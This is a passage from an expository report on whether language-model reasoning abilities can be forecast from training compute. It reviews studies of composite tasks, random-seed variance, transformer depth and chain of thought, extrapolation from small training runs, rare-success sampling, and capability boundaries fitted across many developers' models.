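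Some of the exceptions may occur because networks learn a composite task directly instead of building it from its part. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of tasks in which one could be built from the other, and varied only how often each appeared in training. When the composite was 1.1 times as common as its part, the networks learned the part first, but when it was five times as common, they learned most of the composites first, apparently directly. A developer can therefore change the order in which the same abilities appear by changing the data mix.

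How much warning a developer gets before an ability appears depends on how its parts combine. In the composite parity task, a network that knows three of the four parts can do no better than guess, because the fourth decides the answer. Minniti and colleagues also used a rule under which one part alone settles the answer half the time. Under that rule, the loss fell to a plateau when the network learned the first part and fell again when it learned the second. A developer tracking the loss on that task would have seen the first drop and known that the network still had something to learn. Real reasoning tasks presumably include both kinds.

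If an ability requires several parts, its curve will be steeper than the curve for each part, even when the model learns the parts independently and at random times. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a study of image generators, illustrates this with a simple calculation. If a model has a chance p of learning a part at each training step, the chance that it has a given part by step t is 1 − (1 − p)^t, and the chance that it has all n parts is that number to the power n. If p is 1% and there are five parts, the model has a 63% chance of having a given part by step 100, but only a 10% chance of having all five. By step 300, the chances are 95% and 78%. The scoring explanation uses the same arithmetic, but applies it to whether the model gets each step right instead of whether it has learned each skill.

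The order in which models learn tasks is easier to forecast than the timing. Liu and colleagues found that models reached a fixed accuracy on tasks in a similar order, even across model families, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. A developer could use the order from an earlier model to guess which task a later one will learn next, although the absolute timing varied.

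Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curve of a composite task without testing the model on it. They used the learning curves of tasks that the model represents internally in a similar way, and their predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But the method can't forecast an ability in advance, because it uses the other tasks' scores at the same moment in training and extracts the internal representation from questions that the model already answers correctly. When they used only the simple tasks as a guide, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points, so the simple tasks' curves lacked much of the information needed to predict the composite task.

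### Two groups of runs

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting values and the order of its training data. Changing the seed barely affects the final loss, so most scaling studies train one model at each size and treat it as typical. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single model is typical.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At each model size, they trained 200 copies that differed only in their random seed. At many sizes, some copies had learned to add the longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. As model size increased, the share of successful copies grew and their scores improved, both mostly gradually. But the most common score jumped from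 near zero to high accuracy at the size where successful copies began to outnumber failing ones.

Suppose that a failed run scores 5% and a successful one 90%, and that the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises in a straight line, from 13.5% to 81.5%. But a developer who trains only one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%, even though the probability of success rises smoothly. The size at which the jump occurs depends partly on luck. Most of the other possible series go up and down.

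The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored the same models by the loss on the worst-predicted digit in each answer, which changes continuously, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. They also found a true threshold. Networks with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and at three layers a successful group appeared suddenly. But this threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone who trained one model per size would probably have overestimated the minimum size needed.

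Training a large language model 80 times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from an existing one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Alibaba model with half a billion parameters. They replaced part of its last layers with random numbers and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most of the 80 copies scored near zero because they did not produce a valid answer. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% nearly all scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, nearly all reached that level at 10%. This setup is closer to real models than the addition experiment, but it is weaker evidence because the copies shared almost all of their original training and the two groups differed mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format.

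In full training runs, chance plays the same role in learning simple skills. Baherwani and colleagues studied ten random seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task of repeating an earlier sequence, some of the smallest models never succeeded, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million. The larger models also learned it earlier on average. The bottleneck was attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use at each position. When the team copied the attention patterns of a model that had just learned the task into its previous saved version, that version gained most of the ability. A model has to find the right attention pattern among many, and a nearly right one helps little.

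Baherwani and colleagues also controlled how hard the search was. They trained small transformers to continue sequences in which each new cell depends on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. With longer rows, the loss stayed flat for longer before it fell, and with 512 cells to a row the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right cells, the flat stretch shrank to about 100 steps, whatever the row length. They did not test models above a billion parameters or anything as complex as a mathematical argument.

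A developer who trains one large model needs more than a forecast of the average score. In the example above, the average at the fourth size is 64.5%, but no run will get that score. A more useful forecast would give a 70% chance of success and a score of 90% if the run succeeds. The developer can estimate such chances by training many copies at small sizes, then extrapolate them to larger sizes. This is at least possible, whereas extrapolating from flat scores is not. The result of the large run still depends on chance, but this matters less for a broad test. If a benchmark draws on 100 separate skills, each with a 70% chance of being learned, the model will usually learn about 65 to 75 of them. A forecast for one narrow ability is much less certain because there are no other skills to average over.

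### What a network can compute in one pass

Some abilities may be missing because the network has too few layers to carry them out. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and more training data doesn't add any. Each layer performs many operations in parallel, but an operation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that if a transformer has fixed depth and its numerical precision grows only slowly with input length, it can solve in one pass only problems that a certain class of shallow circuits can also solve. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that there are simple problems these circuits can't solve for inputs of every length, such as tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

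Written steps change this because every token the model writes becomes input to another pass. A model that writes down the arrangement of the cups after each swap only has to work out one swap at a time. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 80,000 layers of computation in sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that if the number of written steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Guhao Feng and colleagues, 2023) proved that a transformer of constant size can solve arithmetic problems and systems of linear equations by writing out the solution. To give the answer at once, a transformer of limited depth would have to grow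 faster than any polynomial as the problems got longer.

Depth also matters in experiments with small networks. Zhao and colleagues' single-layer networks failed at any width. In the composite parity task, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers succeeded, compared with 19 of 40 with one. The deeper networks also learned much faster.

These theorems concern what a network could compute with the right parameters. They don't show that training will find those parameters, or at what problem length a given model will fail. In the cups example, a network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, to handle 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. An 80-layer model has enough layers for this, if it learns the method. So a forecaster can use the theory to identify which kinds of problem will need written steps as they get longer, but not to predict how much compute will produce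 a jump.

Multi-hop questions, which chain facts together, measure how much of the available depth models use. To answer "Which element has an atomic number equal to the number of US states?", a model has to recall 50 and then use it to recall tin. If it must answer immediately, it has to do both lookups in order in a single pass. A model may know both facts and still fail because the first lookup finishes in a later layer than the one that stores the second fact. *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (2024) found a related pattern in tasks that models had to infer from a few examples. Models did well on composite tasks whose parts applied to different pieces of the input, and improved on these with scale, but they struggled when one part had to follow another.

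Recent frontier models do better than that would suggest. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research tested a range of models on chains of well-known facts, which they had to link without writing any steps. The best of them got many two-hop questions right and a smaller share of the three-hop ones, while GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, rarely managed even two hops. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. The strongest models also improved when the prompt included meaningless filler, such as a long count, before the answer. Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel but no extra layers, so without it these models had not been using all the computation that a single pass allows.

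In Greenblatt's results, the ability grows by about one hop over several generations of models, a trend that a forecaster could try to extend. But the developers of most of these models have not published the models' depth or training compute, so no curve relates the number of hops to either. A model that fails at four hops in one pass may also answer the same question easily when it can write down each fact as it goes.

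## Can small training runs predict the reasoning scores of a large one?

A developer that trains its own series of models knows the depth, data and compute behind every score, and can change the scale while keeping the recipe fixed. If small runs can't predict a large model's reasoning scores under these conditions, which are easier than any other forecaster's, there is little hope of predicting them for the whole industry.

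### Two early forecasts

OpenAI made an early forecast of this kind in 2023, for GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a computer marks by running tests on the model's code. OpenAI fitted a power law to the performance of smaller models, trained with up to 1,000 times less compute, and extended it to GPT-4 (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*).

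OpenAI extrapolated the mean logarithm of the pass rate rather than the plain score. A problem's pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that succeed, and taking the logarithm gives hard problems more weight. If a model passes one problem 81% of the time and another 1% of the time, improving to 4% on the harder one raises the average pass rate only from 41% to 42.5%, but it doubles the geometric mean (whose logarithm is the mean log pass rate) from 9% to 18%. The overall trend was smooth, although results on some individual problems did not improve steadily with scale. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI did not disclose its full method and acknowledged that it could not predict some abilities.

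In 2024, Meta forecast Llama 3's accuracy on multiple-choice questions in two stages. It first related compute to the model's loss on the correct options, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy. Very small models, whose accuracy is still near chance, can be used to fit the first relationship but not the second. The method suits multiple-choice questions better than programming problems, which have many correct answers and so no obvious text on which to measure the loss.

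The drawback is that errors in the first stage carry over to the second. Chinchilla's loss was 0.026 nats lower than Gopher's, and its MMLU score was about 7 points higher. At that rate, an error of 0.01 nats (half a per cent) in the predicted loss would shift the predicted score by almost 3 points, and the second curve could add further error.

### One curve from compute to score

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, left out the intermediate loss and fitted the score directly to compute:

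−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, Q follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as it approaches 1. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. With four options, a score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20.

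They chose this law because it fitted, and offer no mechanism for it. But Hu and colleagues had already derived nearly the same formula from the scaling law for loss. If the loss on each token of the answer follows a power law in the number of parameters, N, then −log Q does too, as in the rough fit to GPT-3's addition scores. If the developer always trains on 20 tokens per parameter, compute, C, is 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so a power law in N is also a power law in C with half the exponent. The derivation assumes that the loss on every token falls at the same rate and has no floor, and that one correct answer is far more likely than the other correct ones. The last assumption is doubtful for a chain of thought, which can reach the right number by many routes.

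Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens. The training text was 75% general web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. For the main test, they used 20 tokens per parameter and fitted the law to models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP. They left out any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. Then they predicted the scores of models trained with up to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, 6.7 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

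The predictions were off by an average of 2.0 points across twelve benchmarks. The table lists the average error in points for six of them, along with the errors of a formula that lets the curve bend and has six fitted constants instead of two.

| Benchmark | Content | Simple law | Formula with a bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the most plausible continuation | 3.0 | 1.7 |
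| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| LBPP | Less basic programs | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Average of all twelve | | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The largest absolute error was on GSM8K, which is also the clearest test of multi-step reasoning in the set. The LBPP error was small in absolute terms but larger relative to the scores. It was 13% of the actual scores, which must have been around 11%, while the GSM8K error was about 10% of scores near 58%. The results don't show which formula is better, since the one with a bend was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks.

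### How far the curve can stretch

A worked example shows how the law behaves over longer distances. Suppose a series of models scores 20% at compute C and 40% at 10C. Since −ln 0.20 is 1.61 and −ln 0.40 is 0.92, ten times the compute multiplies this quantity by 0.57. Two more multiplications give 0.52 at 100C and 0.30 at 1,000C, which correspond to scores of 59% and 74%. But the result depends heavily on the second score:

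| Score at C | Score at 10C | Forecast at 100C | Forecast at 1,000C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 54% | 68% |
| 20% | 40% | 59% | 74% |
| 20% | 43% | 64% | 79% |

An error of 3 points in one measurement becomes an error of 5 or 6 points in the forecast. A 3-point error is easy to make, since it is the standard error of a 40% score on a test with 250 questions. A developer can reduce the noise with more questions and more small runs, but that doesn't show whether the law still holds at 1,000C. The tests by Krajewski and colleagues stop at 6.7 times the fitted compute, which is less than one tenfold step.

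The mix of questions can also make the overall score depart from the law. Suppose that half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are hard, and that each half follows the law exactly, with the same exponent. If the overall score is 30% at C and 38% at 10C, the law fitted to those two scores predicts 54% at 1,000C. With one plausible choice of constants (A = 0.5 for the easy half, A = 8 for the hard half, α = 0.25), the true score would be 58%. The easy questions produce most of the early gains, and the hard ones begin to contribute only later. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a separate curve to each question when difficulty varies, then averaging the curves to get the forecast.

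Krajewski and colleagues also compared their law with two-stage forecasts on the same runs. In this comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while the two-stage versions had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7, depending on the shape of the second curve. They attribute the difference to errors accumulating between the stages. That is probably part of the reason, but the two-stage curves also fitted the smaller models less well on average, so the shapes of the curves may have contributed. The comparison favours the direct method for a developer whose small models already score above chance on the benchmark. It provides little evidence about cases where the loss is improving but benchmark scores are not.

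They extended the law in two ways. A version with separate terms for parameters and data predicted larger runs and runs with other ratios of tokens to parameters, with an average error of 1.8 points. Another version added the number of attempts at each programming problem and had an error of 2.8 points on HumanEval.

The training data mattered more than any of these refinements. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second series on C4, an older collection of web text, the models performed at chance on maths and code, despite having the same architecture and up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP of compute. The law again fitted well on eight other benchmarks, with new constants. A developer could not have told from compute alone which of the two series could do school maths. The team also notes that it tested only one type of architecture, scored only pre-trained models, and gave average errors but no calibrated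 ranges around each forecast.

Another direct forecast used far fewer models. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) models scores from training compute and prompt length, using prompts with up to 511 solved examples. It fits a formula to twelve versions of Meta's Llama 2 in two sizes, whose training compute differed only by a factor of two. The formula predicted the arithmetic reasoning score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to within 0.2 points, although that model used more than five times as much compute as any of the twelve. Some of that accuracy may be luck, because fitting a slope requires at least two levels of compute and the paper had only two. Four models from other developers scored 2 to 7 points higher than the formula predicted, which suggests that comparisons between developers are harder.

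### Why most tasks in another study did not fit

The Apple results look hard to reconcile with *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of scaling. On 18 of them, or 39%, the score was close to linear in a simple transformation of the loss. Among the other 28 tasks, some scores fell as the loss improved, some rose and then fell, some were too noisy to read or had no trend, and some stayed low and then rose sharply.

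Experimental details could change the pattern on the same task. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of models trained on several of the same text collections. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one set and followed a clean curve in the other. The two setups differed in the prompt, the architecture and the number of answer options. An experiment can also miss a trend because its models cover too narrow a range of losses. This happened in one set on BoolQ, a test with yes/no questions, while the set with a wider range showed a trend.

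The text used to measure the loss also mattered. On CoQA, which tests question answering in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve faster than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code instead, the order reversed. A developer that never changes its training data can avoid this problem by always using the same validation text, but that doesn't help a developer choosing between two sources of data.

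Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers, according to Berti and colleagues' summary of *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer and others, 2024). Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.35. It answers correctly if the three wrong options get 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, but not if they get 0.45, 0.10 and 0.10, although its loss on the right option is the same in both cases. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong options, and that division may not change smoothly with scale.

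These results are compatible with the Apple forecasts because the two teams tested different things. Lourie and colleagues measured how often one simple function describes the relationship between loss and score across a broad set of tasks. Krajewski and colleagues tested how well a different function, relating compute to score, extrapolates on twelve popular benchmarks. They used a large series of models trained with one recipe and excluded scores near chance. Some of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues classed as irregular follow an S-shaped curve, which the Apple law can describe once scores have begun to rise. Effects like the one involving the wrong answer options can also average out within a single recipe. In the Apple runs, accuracy closely followed several smoother measures, including the log-probability of the right answer, with over 95% of the variation explained.

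The teams agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues warn that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task, and that scores on mixed benchmarks can show steps or reversals. Lourie and colleagues say that predictable curves often exist but that each developer has to check for them. Once scores on a task have started to rise, a developer with a fixed training recipe can probably forecast them to within a few points for the next few-fold increase in compute. The 39% figure is a better guide to the chance that scores on a task picked without such checks will follow a predictable curve, though it applies only to one set of models and one simple type of curve.

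### Badly tuned small models

Some scaling laws appear to fail because researchers tried too few combinations of hyperparameters on the small models. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations at each size, no law was visible. With 16, they could not estimate the law reliably. With 64, it was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately.

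Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries 4 combinations at each size therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. Poor tuning makes the small models look worse than they are, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic.

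The search takes relatively little compute when the models are small. When data grows in step with parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. But good tuning doesn't make a long extrapolation safe. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor.

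They also assume that models with equal loss have equal ability when the pre-training data stays fixed, even if their architectures or hyperparameters differ. They take this idea from Mayilvahanan and others (2025) and check it on a few easy tasks such as ARC-Easy, a set of simpler school science questions, where models with two different architectures fell on a common curve. Results on these tasks are weak evidence about mathematical reasoning, where models this small score zero, although the experiments on loss thresholds also support the idea. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, cite contrary work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in performance.

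Even if equal loss always gives an equal score, that doesn't make scores predictable, because the curve from loss to score could have bends that don't show up in small models. The idea does help a developer choose between two architectures. If one reaches every loss with less compute, it will also reach every ability with less compute, including abilities that nobody has tested. This argument fails if the developer changes the data, and better data is one of the main ways to improve reasoning.

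### Finding an ability before the score moves

All of these methods need small models that succeed often enough to measure. When every small model scores zero, the developer needs another signal. Researchers have tried sampling many answers to each problem, training the models further, and measuring how well the models predict a solution written by someone else.

Hu and colleagues' method, PassUntil, has the model attempt each problem until it has succeeded r times, where r is usually 1 or 2, with a limit of around 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is r/K, where K is the number of attempts. This can detect success rates of about 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero. Unlike partial credit, it measures the chance of a fully correct answer.

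The team trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller models to predict how the largest would do on HumanEval. The forecast was off by 0.05%. A single result that close is partly luck. The extrapolation was also short, since the series included a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the predicted model had at most about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

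If a 30-million-parameter model needs 100,000 attempts of 200 tokens on each of 100 problems, sampling takes 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. That is slightly more than it takes to train the model on 20 tokens per parameter, but tiny compared with the compute needed to train a large model. Stopping at the first success overstates low success rates. A problem with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 gets an average estimate of about 7 in 1,000, because an occasional early success produces a very high estimate. Waiting for two successes reduces the overstatement to about a factor of two. Small models have low success rates on more problems, so this bias could flatten the fitted curve.

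PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because guessing hides any rare real success. On some other tasks, Hu and colleagues found that the success rate rose smoothly but faster than their law predicts, which they call accelerated emergence. They rule out errors accumulating over several steps as the cause and suggest that several circuits in the network contribute to the same answer. On such tasks, a forecast from small models would be too low, however many samples the developer drew.

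Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned saved copies of a model from partway through pre-training, briefly training each one to imitate correct answers before testing it. The ordinary score then becomes informative earlier in pre-training. This makes sense if a model has part of an ability but doesn't yet produce usable answers, like the Qwen copies that scored near zero because they had lost the answer format. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* that fine-tuned scores were among the weakest predictors they tried. But they were comparing these scores with their own method, on the specific problem of using a one-billion-parameter model to track the scores of a 13- or 32-billion-parameter model.

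Their own method, rBridge, measures how well the small model predicts each token of a solution written by a strong model, rather than whether it can solve the problem itself. The researchers give more weight to tokens the strong model was confident about, because they think these carry the reasoning and the rest are mostly formatting and style. On MATH500, a set of hard maths problems, the billion-parameter model's accuracy drifted downwards during training even though its loss on written solutions fell smoothly. Larger models' accuracy improved.

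Koh and colleagues compared models at 15 points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens, on six benchmarks of maths, science, coding and common sense. The rBridge measure on the small model predicted the large model's scores with an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. It predicted them better than the plain accuracy of models 7 to 13 times larger than the small one did. But the large model had to exist already, because the researchers fitted a curve to its scores at most of these points and tested it on the others. The method was therefore mostly filling gaps between known scores. In a harder test, they fitted the curve on one training dataset and applied it to another, using a model with 1 billion parameters to predict the scores of one with 7 billion. They report low errors, but for only one pair of datasets.

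Measures of this kind may be most useful for choosing data. Koh and colleagues trained models with fewer than 100 million parameters on 25 datasets to predict which datasets would be better for a model with 1.2 billion. The small models' rBridge scores ranked about 81% of the pairs of datasets correctly. Other measures needed at least 100 times more compute to do as well. The team had to use easier benchmarks because results on MATH500 were too noisy even in the larger model.

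Patel and colleagues built 80 measures of how well a model predicts an expert's solution, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely ones, or how uncertain the model is at each point. Unlike rBridge, these measures need only the text of the solution, so the expert can be a person or a model whose probabilities are not public. In ranking the same 25 datasets, the best measure put over 85% of pairs in the right order, using about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute.

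They also tested real extrapolation, though within a single training run. They used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to predict its final scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute. The typical error was 2.4 points with their measures, 5.9 with the loss on web text, and 5.5 with compute alone. Their measures were the most accurate on only five of ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, they missed by 6.9 points, while the prediction from compute alone was almost exact.

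All ten tests were multiple-choice, and Patel and colleagues class them as non-reasoning tasks. On six harder benchmarks, including contest maths and programming, they extrapolated the measures, but not the scores, to about four times the compute with small errors. Predicting the scores from the measures requires a second curve, as in the forecast for Llama 3, and a developer can fit that curve only once some model has begun to solve the problems.

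## Does compute predict reasoning across models from different developers?

Governments, investors and rival companies can't see a developer's small training runs, but they can fit curves to finished models. They give models from many developers the same tests and fit the scores to each model's training compute, estimated as 6 × N × D, where N is the published number of parameters and D is the published number of training tokens. This observational method needs no training runs, and it covers far more models than any one developer could afford to train. But nobody assigned the compute at random. Companies with large budgets also tend to have better data and more engineers, and a model from 2025 differs from one from 2022 in much more than size. A fitted curve therefore mixes the effect of compute with the effects of these other differences.

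### The same compute in different families

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) took this approach in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using 77 base models from 21 families (a family is one developer's series of models in several sizes). They gathered scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, and found that models good at one test were usually good at the others. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of the scores that best account for the differences between models. Three averages captured about 97% of the variation. The first, which captured nearly 80%, measures general ability and gives school maths the largest weight. The second separates maths and programming from common sense, and the third mostly reflects programming.

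Within each family, the general factor rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the line differed from family to family. The straight line is weaker evidence for a family like Llama 2, which has only three sizes. On the published lines, the factor at 10^23 FLOP is 0.12 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Alibaba's Qwen and −0.13 for BLOOM, an open multilingual model. Llama 2 would need about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP to match that Qwen value but only a third of 10^23 FLOP to match BLOOM's, a tenfold difference between two families at the same compute.

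Ruan and colleagues therefore used the three factors, instead of compute, to predict scores on new tasks. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of weaker models, usually the 47 trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP), and tested it on stronger ones. Four of the tasks came from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. The table gives the typical error on the stronger models in points, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error.

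| Task | Predicted from compute | Predicted from the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Compute alone predicted arithmetic performance poorly across models from many developers, with errors of up to a third of the whole scale. The factors predicted it much better, even though many of the weaker models scored little above chance.

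The factors also suggest that the benefit of chain of thought grows gradually with ability instead of appearing at a threshold. Ruan and colleagues express a model's ability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. At 10^22 FLOP on this scale, their fitted GSM8K scores are 2% without chain of thought and 3% with it. The scores are 7% and 19% at 10^23 FLOP, and 18% and 64% at 10^24 FLOP.

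The factors also predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two tests in which a model has to take actions over many rounds. Ruan and colleagues held out the strongest tenth of the models (GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard). The typical error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard. Programming skill had the largest weight in both predictions. Neither prediction used compute, because the developers of the strongest models had not published it.

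A forecaster can't use this method on a model that doesn't exist yet, because the factors come from the model's own test scores. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The curves predicted the newer models' performance well, but the inputs were those models' own results on the eight benchmarks. To forecast from compute instead, the forecaster also needs the line that relates compute to the factors in that model's family, and a new family has no line until its developer has trained models of several sizes.

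### The best score for a given budget

Another way to handle the differences between developers is to forecast only the best models' performance. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated capability boundaries from about 7,000 models. Around 5,000 of the results came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models that closed in March 2025, and the team tested more than 2,000 other models itself. Nearly all the models are post-trained versions of a base model, and the team assigned each one its base model's pre-training compute.

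If C is that compute and z is its logarithm to base 10, the boundary is

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

where y₀ is the floor, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and a and b set the position and steepness of the rise. The fitting rule penalizes a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as an equally distant score below it (0.98 against 0.02), which pushes the curve up until about 2% of the models lie above it. The team preferred this to fitting the single best score, which depends on how many people tried and on whether one of them cheated. One model built on the smallest Llama 3.2 scored 48% on hard maths problems, for example, while the next best with the same base scored 8%.

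At 10^24 FLOP, the fitted boundaries are:

| Benchmark | Content | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 0.83 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult BIG-Bench tasks, many with several steps | 0.70 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions with up to ten options | 0.56 |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of contest maths | 0.54 |
| MuSR | Deduction from long stories | 0.54 |
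| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.42 |

The boundary is drawn so that 98% of models at a given level of compute score no higher. A score of 0.70 is therefore better read as one that a developer with 10^24 FLOP is unlikely to beat. Zhang and colleagues describe the boundary as what a competent developer can reliably reach, which is too generous.

### How well the boundary held

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundary lasts by dividing the leaderboard into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitting the curve to one period and checking it on the next. The share of new models below the old boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98% on four of the six benchmarks, including two reasoning tests, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR. Too many newer models beat the boundary on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, mainly in the earliest comparison.

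This result is weaker than it sounds. The share below the boundary can't exceed 100%, so even a curve that is far too high misses the target by only 2 points. The team's other measure, the fitting penalty, would detect this error, and it also stayed stable on the four benchmarks. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. Many models in consecutive periods also shared a base model. The leaderboard data include over 600 versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, spread over all four periods and all with the same compute value. The team lists only 26 base models with at least ten versions in any period, so the data contain far fewer than 7,000 independent observations about compute.

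The comparison also left out any new model whose compute fell outside the range of the earlier period. The test therefore shows that the boundary can stay in place for a few months at compute levels developers have already used. It didn't cover models trained with ten times more compute, which are the ones most people want to forecast.

The team's own 2,000 models test the old boundaries over a longer period, since they include releases up to March 2026. The best scores mostly stayed under those boundaries, and the main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5. The boundary on that benchmark rose mainly among models with a lot of compute and hardly at all among small ones.

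A second fit uses model size and date. For models with 13 billion parameters, its boundary on MATH Level 5 rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end, and its boundary on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.15 to 0.52. These are values of the fitted formula, not scores of particular models. Some of the rise comes from compute, because developers now train small models on much more text. Training a 13-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter and 10^24 FLOP with 13 trillion tokens. But even at 10^24 FLOP, the first fit, which pools models of all dates, gives only 0.54 on MATH Level 5. Someone who had used that number to guess the limit for a new model in 2026 would probably have guessed far too low.

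Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so post-training added little there, but they were well below it on MATH Level 5. This contrast makes sense if knowledge takes up room in a network and contest maths depends more on training. Zhang and colleagues found that GPQA scores rose with compute among frontier models on public leaderboards, but they found no relation between compute and scores on MATH Level 5 or mock versions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

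One possible reason for the maths gains is that the answers had leaked into the training text. The team checked for this using the 2025 edition of the examination, which became public in February 2025. If models released later had memorized it, they should score higher on it than their results on an older maths set would suggest. Across 90 models there was a small difference in that direction, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The older set was public before any of these models came out, so this check can't show whether its answers leaked.

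### Practising for the test

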